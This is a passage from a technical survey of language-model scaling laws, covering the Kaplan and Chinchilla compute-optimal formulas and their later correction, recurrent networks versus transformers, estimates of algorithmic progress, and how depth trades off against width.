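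The returns diminish faster when something else is scarce. Kaplan and colleagues combined size and data in the formula

loss = [(N_c/N)^(0.076/0.103) + D_c/D]^0.103,

where N_c is 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c is 1.8 × 10^13. (The exponent for data is slightly different here because they fitted both quantities together.) Suppose that only 2.2 billion tokens are available, about a tenth of their collection. Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters then lowers the loss by 8 per cent instead of 16. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 3 per cent, and no model, however large, gets below about 2.53 nats. To avoid this penalty, they calculated, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data.

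### Dividing a compute budget

A developer usually knows roughly how much computation is affordable and has to choose between a larger model and a longer run. A transformer needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many again. Total training compute is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where D is now the number of tokens processed in training. With C fixed, doubling N halves D. The compute-optimal model is the one whose size gives the lowest loss for that C.

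Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With a thousand times as much compute, a developer would build a model about 155 times as large and train it on only 6.5 times as many tokens. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Large models learned more from each token, so it was best to stop training early, with the loss still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach.

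Kaplan and colleagues' formulas could not all hold indefinitely. Under the compute law, the loss falls as C^(−0.050), where C is training compute. But if data grows only as C^0.27, the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03) under the data law, so the two predictions eventually cross. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They expected the scaling laws to fail at or before that point, and conjectured that a model there might have learned all the reliable information in text.

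### Chinchilla and Gopher

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the recommended division of compute between model size and data was wrong. Most of the largest models of the time had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The group trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways.

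In the first method, the researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest loss for every amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For a given budget, the loss plotted against model size forms a valley, because a small model lacks capacity and a large one is trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each valley and read off its lowest point. In the third, they fitted Rosenfeld's core formula to all the final losses and calculated the optimum from it.

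These methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a thousandfold increase in compute would multiply each by about 32. This exponent also nearly removes the contradiction in the earlier laws. If data grows as C^0.5, the loss can fall as C^(−0.0475) under the data law, which is almost the same rate as in the compute law.

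DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By the new estimates, a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one with 70 billion on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and called it Chinchilla. They report that Chinchilla did better than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text they tested from a collection called the Pile, although for one kind the two losses per byte are equal to three decimal places. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. It also needed roughly a quarter of the arithmetic for each token, because it had a quarter of the parameters.

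This was a useful test of the scaling formula because the run was far larger than any used to fit it. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, however. Chinchilla used an improved version of Gopher's training algorithm, stored its weights more precisely during training and had a slightly different tokenizer. A smaller experiment showed that the first two changes together were enough to lower the loss. Chinchilla also trained on four times as much text, which was therefore more likely to include test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two runs at that scale. A better-controlled test used a much smaller compute budget of 10^21 FLOP. In that test, a model with 2.80 billion parameters reached a lower final loss than one with 4.74 billion, which was close to the size recommended by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues.

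Both Gopher and Chinchilla had 80 layers, and Chinchilla was half as wide. The saving of 210 billion parameters came entirely from width.

### The formula and its correction

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted was

loss = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849.

The paper prints these exponents as 0.34 and 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the fuller values in comments in its source files, after noticing that the printed formula fitted the paper's own data badly. They had recovered 240 of the data points from a figure by reading the position and colour of each dot. Even with the fuller values, the formula didn't fit as well as it should have. One of the lead researchers on the original paper then confirmed the reason. The fitting program had averaged its errors where it should have added them up, which made them so small that it stopped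 searching too soon. This also explained the published confidence intervals, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refitted formula is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The table gives the losses that the two versions predict for Gopher and Chinchilla. Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
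|---|---|---|
| Original: irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Original: loss from limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Original: loss from limited data | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| **Original: total** | **1.967** | **1.921** |
| Refit: irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Refit: loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Refit: loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| **Refit: total** | **2.000** | **1.974** |

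In both versions, limited data adds far more to Gopher's loss than limited size does. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss a little, but its additional training data lowers it by more.

The terms also show where the optimum lies. With compute fixed, making the model 1 per cent larger means training on about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The size term then falls by α per cent and the data term rises by β per cent, so at the best size

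α × size term = β × data term.

For Chinchilla, the two sides are both 0.028 in the refitted version. They are 0.029 and 0.041 in the original version, by which the model should have been smaller still. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and the way Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with them, so the correction did not change the practical advice. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work that found a lower ratio best for higher-quality text.

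The size of the predicted gain is less certain. The original formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss will be 2.4 per cent below Gopher's, while the refit predicts 1.3 per cent. The measured difference was 3.5 per cent on the part of the Pile taken from ordinary web pages. Other improvements in Chinchilla's training may account for some of that difference, although the formula describes a different mixture of text.

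### What the irreducible loss does to the gains

Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their data without a constant for irreducible loss. They knew that the loss had to level off somewhere, but their models seemed too far from that level to show where. Including the constant changes the calculation of diminishing returns. The refitted formula gives these losses for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each row uses 100 times as much compute as the one before, and the models in the last two rows are larger than any used in the fit.

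| Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the irreducible 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.44 | 1.62 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.71 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.88 | 0.06 |

The total loss falls by 26 per cent at the first step and by only 4 per cent at the last, so now even the proportional gain shrinks. But the part above the irreducible loss still falls by 56 per cent at every step. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that this reducible part might be the more meaningful measure near the limit, where even a small decrease could represent a large improvement in quality. The table could therefore be used to support a forecast that progress will slow or a forecast that it will continue.

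The limit is poorly known. Correcting the fitting error moved it by 0.12 nats, more than twice the difference in loss that either formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues give their estimate a standard error of 0.03, but that assumes the formula has the right shape.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the step size explained why their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues. Training programs usually lower the step size gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models and treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs, although the step size had hardly begun to fall by then. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. *Agentic Large Language Models* gave a similar account in 2026, saying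 that the earlier study had relied on the early parts of unfinished runs.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation. They reproduced the earlier result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then changed the procedure one step at a time. The table shows the exponent for the best model size on two collections of web text.

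| Procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the arithmetic in the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also lower the step size over the length of each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Instead keep the step size constant, but tune it, the batch size and another setting to model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

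The first row should be compared with 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues obtained before adjusting for batch size. Lowering the learning rate over each run closed little of the gap between their result and that of Hoffmann and colleagues. The last procedure does not lower the learning rate during a run, and its result still agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues.

The other changes matter because the original procedure put small runs at a disadvantage. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the output layer's arithmetic. In a network with six layers and a width of 384, that layer has 19 million parameters and the rest of the network has only 11 million. In the largest version of GPT-2, it has about 5 per cent of the total. Leaving it out makes small models seem to use less compute than they do, which lowers the apparent best size at small compute budgets and steepens the line.

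The warm-up had a similar effect. It lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, which was longer than some of the small models should have trained. Those models needed extra tokens to finish it. With half a million tokens in a batch, small compute-optimal models also received only a few hundred updates. Both problems pushed the apparent optimum at small budgets towards smaller models and more data. The problems faded as budgets grew, so the best model size seemed to rise very quickly.

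Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a compatible conclusion by simulation. They calculated what the Chinchilla study would have found if it had excluded embedding parameters and used only small models, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's. They attribute much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted, while Porian and colleagues also needed differences in training settings to explain it.

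Hoffmann and colleagues found that their relation between compute and the best model size was slightly curved, so fits to the smallest runs gave different predictions from fits to the largest. They thought they might still be overestimating the best size for very large compute budgets.

### Training past the optimum and repeating data

The compute-optimal size minimises the compute needed in training to reach a given loss, but a popular model may process far more text in use than it did in training. Training a smaller model for longer can then reduce total compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained, because a small model takes less compute to run.

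The refitted formula gives a rough estimate of the extra training this requires. To match Chinchilla's predicted loss, a model of half the size would need about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30 per cent more compute, but processing each token afterwards would take about half as much. A model a quarter of the size would need about 29 trillion tokens and five times the training compute. A 10-billion-parameter model could not match Chinchilla with any amount of data, because its size term alone adds 0.160 nats to the loss, while Chinchilla's size and data terms together add 0.157. The last two results are well outside the range of the experiments, whose training runs ended at around 500 billion tokens, so they mainly illustrate how the training required grows as the model shrinks.

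The formula assumes that all this text is new. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that made less than one full pass through their data, and left repeated passes to later work. Their D is the number of tokens processed, so if repeated tokens counted as new, the data term would shrink toward zero for a model trained endlessly on one book. Kaplan and colleagues derived their data law differently. They trained a 36-layer model on subsets of their text and stopped when the held-out loss no longer fell, so their D is the number of tokens in the subset, however many times the model processed them. On the smallest subsets, of about 20 million tokens, a single pass took only 40 updates. Overfitting began very early, and the losses no longer followed their combined formula for model size and data.

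### Different curves through the same points

A line can fit the data closely and still have a misleading exponent. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues on OpenWebText2, the line with the misleading exponent of 0.864 explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the best model size, and so did the line with the corrected exponent of 0.518. A flaw that changes gradually with scale can alter a line's slope while leaving it straight, so the problem isn't visible in the plot.

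The choice of formula raises the same difficulty. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas and compares the result with Chinchilla's on several sets of training runs. On one full set, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5 per cent of the variation and the new one 99.8 per cent. But the new formula's error was about two thirds lower than Chinchilla's when predicting beyond the fitted range of model sizes, and more than half lower when predicting beyond the fitted range of data. For the most distant runs, the two formulas had about the same error, and a modified Chinchilla fit did better than either. On a restricted selection of the same runs, the new formula's error for the most distant ones was less than a sixth of Chinchilla's. Researchers are still improving the formula, and the best choice depends on which runs they have and how far beyond them they want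 to predict.

Even with the formula settled, its five constants must be fitted carefully. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of the difficulties of estimating scaling laws, describes the standard procedure, still the one from the Chinchilla work. A program searches from each of 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result, since a single search may end at a poor one.

These experiments establish that, for a given training procedure and enough data, increasing a model's size lowers its loss, because the researchers set the number of parameters themselves. A developer can also use a fitted curve to estimate fairly accurately what a somewhat larger run will achieve with the same procedure. The curve does not give a reliable estimate of the irreducible loss if the runs used to fit it had losses well above that level, and a different procedure may have a different curve. The first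 caveat Kaplan and colleagues listed was that they had no theory of the scaling laws, which they wrote made it difficult to determine when the laws could be trusted.

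## Experiments that trained recurrent networks and transformers side by side

To find out how much of the gain in language models comes from the transformer, researchers need scaling curves for both transformers and LSTMs, measured on the same text. If a transformer always needs, say, a quarter of the training compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, developers could have got the same results from LSTMs by using four times as much compute. But if the transformer's loss falls faster with scale, that multiple keeps growing, and the largest models might have been impractical to train as LSTMs.

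### A constant saving and a growing one

Researchers express such a difference as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which one method cuts the training compute that another needs for the same loss. Here are three invented designs, with C in arbitrary units of compute and the loss measured above its irreducible level:

old design: 4 × C^(−0.1)

shifted design: 3.48 × C^(−0.1)

steeper design: 4 × C^(−0.125)

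With 1,000 units of compute, the old design has a loss of 2.00. If the old design uses C units, the steeper design has the same loss when its own compute, raised to the power 0.125, equals C^0.1. It therefore needs C^0.8 units. For a C of 1,000 that is about 250, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 4.

| Compute of the old design | Loss | Saving with the shifted design | Saving with the steeper design |
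|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 100,000 | 1.26 | 4 times | 10 times |
| 10 billion | 0.40 | 4 times | 100 times |

On logarithmic axes, the shifted design's line runs parallel to the old one, while the steeper design's line moves away from it. Someone who compared the designs only at 1,000 units could not tell the two improvements apart. Below one unit, the steeper design is worse than the old one.

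### Early and late tokens in a text

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web pages as their transformers, with the same 1,024 tokens of context, and measured the loss at each position in the text. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers with the same number of parameters (not counting embeddings), but they predicted later tokens less well. This fits the idea that the LSTM's fixed-size state limits its predictions, because there is little to remember near the start of a text.

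The transformer's advantage therefore depends on the length of the text, and will probably look smaller in an average over 100 tokens than in one over 1,000. The comparison also holds the number of parameters equal, which doesn't guarantee equal compute. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers that reuse the same parameters in several layers did slightly better for a given number of parameters, but needed more arithmetic for each one.

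### Different slopes for speech

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) of Amazon trained recurrent networks and transformers on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands, converting each second of audio into 100 short lists of numbers. Each network had to reproduce the latest list and predict the next nine. To compare the two designs, Droppo and Elibol fitted a curve for each to the lowest loss that any model reached with a given amount of compute.

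| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent | 0.167 | 0.197 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 63.5 times as much | 33.7 times as much |

The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the transformer's line is steeper, so it should overtake them as the models grow. By these exponents, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's relative saving by about 1.4. This evidence for a growing advantage comes from sound rather than text, and the loss measures the size of the error, not a probability.

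### LSTMs and transformers on web text

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison for language in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text with the same tokenizer. The LSTM had a single layer and followed the settings of Melis and colleagues, except that they omitted dropout because it made the model worse on this much larger supply of text. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, then fitted a formula for the best learning rate at any model size.

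They also trained two kinds of transformer. The modern one had the components that were standard by 2023, and the other went back to 2017-style choices for four of them. They then fitted

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

to the best results of each design, where 1.9 nats is the irreducible loss and C is the training compute in FLOP.

| Network | Exponent α | Constant A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |
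| Transformer, 2017-style | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Transformer, modern | 0.093 | 86.2 |

At a total loss of 5.3 nats, which is 3.4 above the irreducible level, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At 4.4 nats it needed 29 times as much. Extending the lines to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. (The rounded constants in the table give about 7 and 25 for the first two figures, so even the fourth decimal place of an exponent matters.)

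The saving grows because the exponents differ. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, so the saving grows as C^0.28 and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. The exponents of the two transformers are almost the same, which suggests that changes to the transformer since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

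### Small savings that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues also measured these later changes one at a time, in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Change | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| A newer bending function in the feed-forward network (SwiGLU instead of GELU) | 1.17 times |
| Position information added by rotating queries and keys, instead of by sine waves | 1.44 times |
| Normalising before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
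| A simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean | 1.09 times |
| A different schedule for the step size | less than 1.05 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size to each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |

The 2017-style transformer lacked all of these except AdamW. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute, but the fitted lines gave a factor of only 1.33. Individual training curves gave 2.7, so the total is uncertain, but both estimates are below the product. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

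### Progress measured from different starting points

These results matter for estimates of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had analysed hundreds of published language models and concluded that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Multiplying the 7.9-fold saving over the LSTM by estimates from other work for mixture-of-experts layers (2 times), better data (3 times) and better tokenizers (1.6 times) gives a gain of about 76 times.

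At the compute of a large training run in 2023, which they take to be 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their total is much higher:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better division between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

The transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which turns the product into a sum. Gundlach and colleagues left out data and tokenizers because they considered the effects too uncertain. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but they cite Whitfill's (2025) argument that selection effects in the historical record may have inflated that estimate about tenfold.

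The factor of 3.7 is calculated rather than measured. The calculation assumes that developers followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues exactly and then switched to the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues, and it uses the Chinchilla formula as first printed. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the same calculation gives about 2.4.

If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the design used as the baseline. Suppose a laboratory adopts the steeper design from the invented example and invents nothing afterwards, but trains each new model with more compute. Its efficiency gain over the old design rises from 4 to 10 and eventually to 100, which looks like continuing progress in methods, but its gain over the steeper design stays at 1. Gundlach and colleagues make the same calculation for transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, using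 the estimate that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. The gain grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but is a constant factor of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer.

Someone training at 10^16 FLOP would have seen much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods brought perhaps a 20-fold gain at that scale, compared with about a 32-fold gain from a decade of hardware improvement at the pace of Moore's law.

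### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The fitted lines start at 10^16 FLOP. Estimating compute as 6 × N × D gives about 10^17 FLOP for the largest LSTM run and about 2 × 10^17 for the largest transformer run. The result for 2023 therefore takes a trend measured over about one order of magnitude of compute and extrapolates it over five more. Even the 29-fold saving seems to involve some extrapolation, because on the fitted line an LSTM would need roughly 10^18 FLOP to reach that loss.

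Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger. With the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain by 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the better use of data still account for most of the gain, but a figure like 3,360 is only a rough guide.

The assumed irreducible loss makes less difference. Fitting its value instead of assuming it gave a result near 1.9 for the LSTM and both transformers, and assuming anything from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the exponents relatively little. Using the same value for both designs creates a subtler problem. If LSTMs of any size cannot use some distant information, their loss will level off higher than a transformer's, and a formula with a shared irreducible loss could represent that difference as a lower exponent.

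The choice of LSTM is a more serious concern. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, since Melis and colleagues had shown that carefully tuned LSTMs performed much better than earlier published results suggested. The training program also cut off the LSTM's gradients after 32 tokens, so the LSTM could not directly learn relations across longer distances. But the short texts, only 128 tokens long, also put the transformer at a disadvantage by giving it little chance to benefit from distant context.

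The shape of the networks may also have affected the slopes. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the largest LSTM's output layer needed 19.3 million of the network's 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The output layer therefore accounted for some 94 per cent of the network's arithmetic. In the largest transformer, which was narrower and had 16 layers, its share was less than half. Porian and colleagues had shown that the output layer can distort slopes measured on small models, so the LSTM's exponent might be different at sizes where this layer accounts for little of the arithmetic. A second recurrent layer would reduce the output layer's share, but Gundlach and colleagues found that two-layer LSTMs were worse at every size they tried and had a lower exponent.

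The transformer's advantage over this kind of LSTM probably grows, since two studies found that it did, using different data and different kinds of loss. How fast it grows is much less certain.

### Whether equal exponents contradict this

Hestness and colleagues had found the same exponents across designs, but those exponents were for data, not compute, and none of their language models was a transformer. Two designs could have the same exponent for data even if one needed a model that grew faster with the data, and therefore more compute.

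Their two-layer and four-layer LSTMs both had a data exponent of about 0.066, but the best model size grew as the data to the power 0.69 with two layers and 0.78 with four. If both made the same number of passes through the data, compute would grow as the data to the power 1.69 and 1.78, and the exponents for compute would be about 0.039 and 0.037. These differ by only about 5 per cent, whereas the modern transformer's exponent in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues is 39 per cent higher than the LSTM's.

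The two findings are therefore compatible, but following the suggestion to compare designs on small datasets is risky when one design's advantage grows with scale. A researcher who compared only Droppo and Elibol's smallest speech models would have chosen the LSTM.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

An LSTM's training is slow because each state depends on the one before through a function that bends. If the bend is removed from that step, the recurrence becomes

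h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t,

where a_t and b_t depend only on the current token. Two steps then combine into one of the same form:

h_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × h_0 + (a_2 × b_1 + b_2).

A GPU can process 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds by combining all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, uses this method, called a parallel scan. One version of xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, has a linear recurrence and also trains in parallel.

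*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared the xLSTM with a transformer in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The texts were normally 8,192 tokens long, with some runs at 2,048 and 16,384. The xLSTM had a lower loss for the same compute throughout, but the exponents relating loss to compute were nearly identical. They were 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer at 22 training tokens per parameter, and 0.047 and 0.049 at 550. So the xLSTM's advantage stays roughly constant as compute grows and may even shrink slightly, although Beck and colleagues write that it "outscales" the transformer.

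Beck and colleagues also found that the best xLSTMs and transformers had about the same loss when they had the same number of parameters. The xLSTM did better with a fixed amount of compute because its recurrence uses less than attention does, which leaves enough for a larger network. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, the length-dependent part of attention over 8,192 tokens takes two thirds as much compute as the rest of the network at a width of 1,024, but only a sixth as much at 4,096. This would explain why the xLSTM's advantage shrinks a little as models grow. Beck and colleagues include the developers of xLSTM, and they based the training settings for both designs on those of an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favoured it. They compared only loss and speed, and didn't test how well the models performed tasks.

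Removing the nonlinearity from the recurrence has a drawback, because the recurrence affects what a network can compute. *ParaTTT* (2026) notes this and describes a recent design that keeps the nonlinearity but has to process its tokens in sequence. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) kept both the nonlinearity and parallel training. Their method starts with estimates of all the states of a text, replaces the recurrence near those estimates with a linear one, solves that with a parallel scan, and uses the result as the next set of estimates. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tested. To keep the computation manageable, they simplified the LSTM so that each number in the state depends only on its own previous value (and on its partner in the LSTM's second vector), and later layers mix the numbers.

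| Network, about 7 billion parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 |
| Simplified LSTM | 9.16 |
| Simplified gated recurrent unit | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

The simplified LSTM's loss was about 0.04 nats lower than the transformer's. On a synthetic test of recalling items from earlier in the text, single-layer versions of all four networks scored 100 per cent. On another test, determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, the two networks with nonlinear recurrence scored 100 per cent, while the transformer and Mamba2 did little better than guessing.

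Attention thus doesn't appear to be necessary for a low average loss, at least up to 7 billion parameters. But something besides the lack of parallel training must have made the old LSTM less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues still found a large gap when they counted only arithmetic, which excludes the time a GPU spends waiting for an LSTM. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) attributes the LSTM's replacement partly to the transformer's lower loss for a given number of parameters and context length.

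The successful recurrent networks also use most of the transformer's structure. Danieli and colleagues started with a transformer, replaced its attention with recurrent cells, and added two components from Mamba. The xLSTM likewise alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward ones. Many layers, residual connections and large feed-forward networks may therefore explain part of the transformer's advantage over the single-layer LSTM. To find out, researchers would need to add these features to an old LSTM one at a time, which none of these studies did.

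Attention may still be useful in small amounts. Beck and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which hybrid networks, which combine attention with less compute-intensive layers of this kind, did better than transformers. They did not test hybrids of attention and xLSTM, so their results can't show whether a few attention layers would improve a strong recurrent network.

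## What depth adds beyond the number of parameters

Depth is one difference between today's language models and the single-layer LSTM. Its contribution is hard to measure because adding layers also adds parameters. For example, the 64-layer character model of 2018 had five times as many parameters as the 12-layer one it beat, so its lower loss could have come from its size alone.

A fairer test changes depth and width together so that the number of parameters stays the same. That number is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so a network with four times as many layers has to be half as wide. Networks with 3 layers of width 4,096, 12 layers of width 2,048 and 48 layers of width 1,024 all have about 604 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They also need nearly the same training compute, because the arithmetic per token depends mostly on the number of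 parameters. (The length-dependent part of attention's cost doubles with each fourfold increase in depth, but for short texts it is a small part of the total.)

### Different shapes at the same size

Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers of different shapes on web text, from 2 layers of width 128 to 207 layers of width 768. A transformer with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 reached a loss within 3 per cent of that of a transformer with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape of the largest GPT-2. When they plotted loss against the number of parameters, only networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme ratios of depth to width clearly departed from the common trend.

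In Kaplan and colleagues' data, depth seemed to matter very little when they left the embeddings out of the parameter count and a lot when they included them. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 2-layer network of width 1,024 and an 8-layer network of width 512 would both have 25 million parameters in their layers, but the token embeddings would bring the totals to 77 million and 51 million. If the two networks had the same loss, a plot of loss against total parameters would make the deeper one look better, because it has a third fewer of them.

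A 3 per cent difference in loss is small, but by the paper's scaling exponents, making it up in other ways would take about 1.5 times as many parameters or 1.8 times as much training compute. At this model size, the difference is about 0.07 nats, compared with the paper's estimate of about 0.02 for a change of random seed. Shape therefore matters much less than size, but choosing it well could still save a developer a lot of money.

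*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 theoretical prediction by Levine and colleagues that the best depth grows only as the logarithm of the width. If so, each doubling of the width would call for the same small number of extra layers, and depth would help most in networks that are shallow for their width.

Average loss may also hide benefits of depth on particular tasks. In a 2021 study of pretraining and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), Tay and colleagues found that depth and width matter differently for different tasks, according to *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026).

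### The claim that large models are too deep

Fahim and Karim argue that a model's shape matters a great deal. They trained 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers on a large public collection of text. These are the losses of their larger models.

| Approximate size | Layers | Width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 | 2,560 | 2.847 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 1,792 | 2.821 |
| 1 billion | 48 | 1,280 | 2.839 |
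| 1 billion | 64 | 1,152 | 2.897 |
| 1 billion | 80 | 1,024 | 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 3,840 | 2.553 |
| 3 billion | 40 | 2,432 | 2.519 |
| 3 billion | 72 | 1,792 | 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2.298 |
| 7 billion | 64 | 2,816 | 2.417 |

In the largest pair, the 64-layer model's loss was 0.12 nats higher than the 32-layer model's. The deeper model was also 7 per cent smaller, but under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, that difference in size accounts for only about 0.01 nats of the gap.

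Fahim and Karim conclude that every width has a critical depth beyond which more layers raise the loss, even though the added layers increase the number of parameters. They attribute this to gradients weakening as they pass back through the network, so that the lowest layers of a deep, narrow network hardly learn. By their formula, GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep, though they say this extrapolation needs testing.

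A deeper network can always copy a shallower one of the same width, so if extra layers raise the loss, the training is at fault. This makes the training settings crucial. Fahim and Karim used the same peak step size for every shape, although one that suits 32 layers may not suit 64. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) point to CompleteP, a method that lets developers carry settings over from one depth to another and train very deep transformers efficiently. Fahim and Karim acknowledge that techniques for stabilising deep networks might raise the critical depth.

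They also trained each shape only once, with the same random seed. Their standard errors come from fluctuations near the end of a run and don't measure how much a second run would differ. This weakens their most direct test, which kept the width at 512. The loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a variation of 0.02 between seeds, so the rise and fall could be mostly chance.

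The theory in Fahim and Karim's paper is weaker than the measurements. They derive that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is training compute. But the formula they minimise contains depth and width only as the product layers × width², so it cannot determine the two separately. Their rule for the critical depth gives about 19 layers at a width of 2,432, but their best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 layers at that width. They also give two sizes for the 64-layer model, 6.38 and 7.08 billion parameters, and only the first fits its stated shape.

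The paper's measurements are closer to those of 2020 than its title suggests. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the loss varies by less than 1 per cent between 12 and 48 layers and rises clearly only at 64. The 7-billion-parameter result is a reasonable warning about very deep, narrow networks trained with ordinary settings. But it compares only two shapes, each trained once, so it can't show which depth is best.

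### Looking inside a trained model

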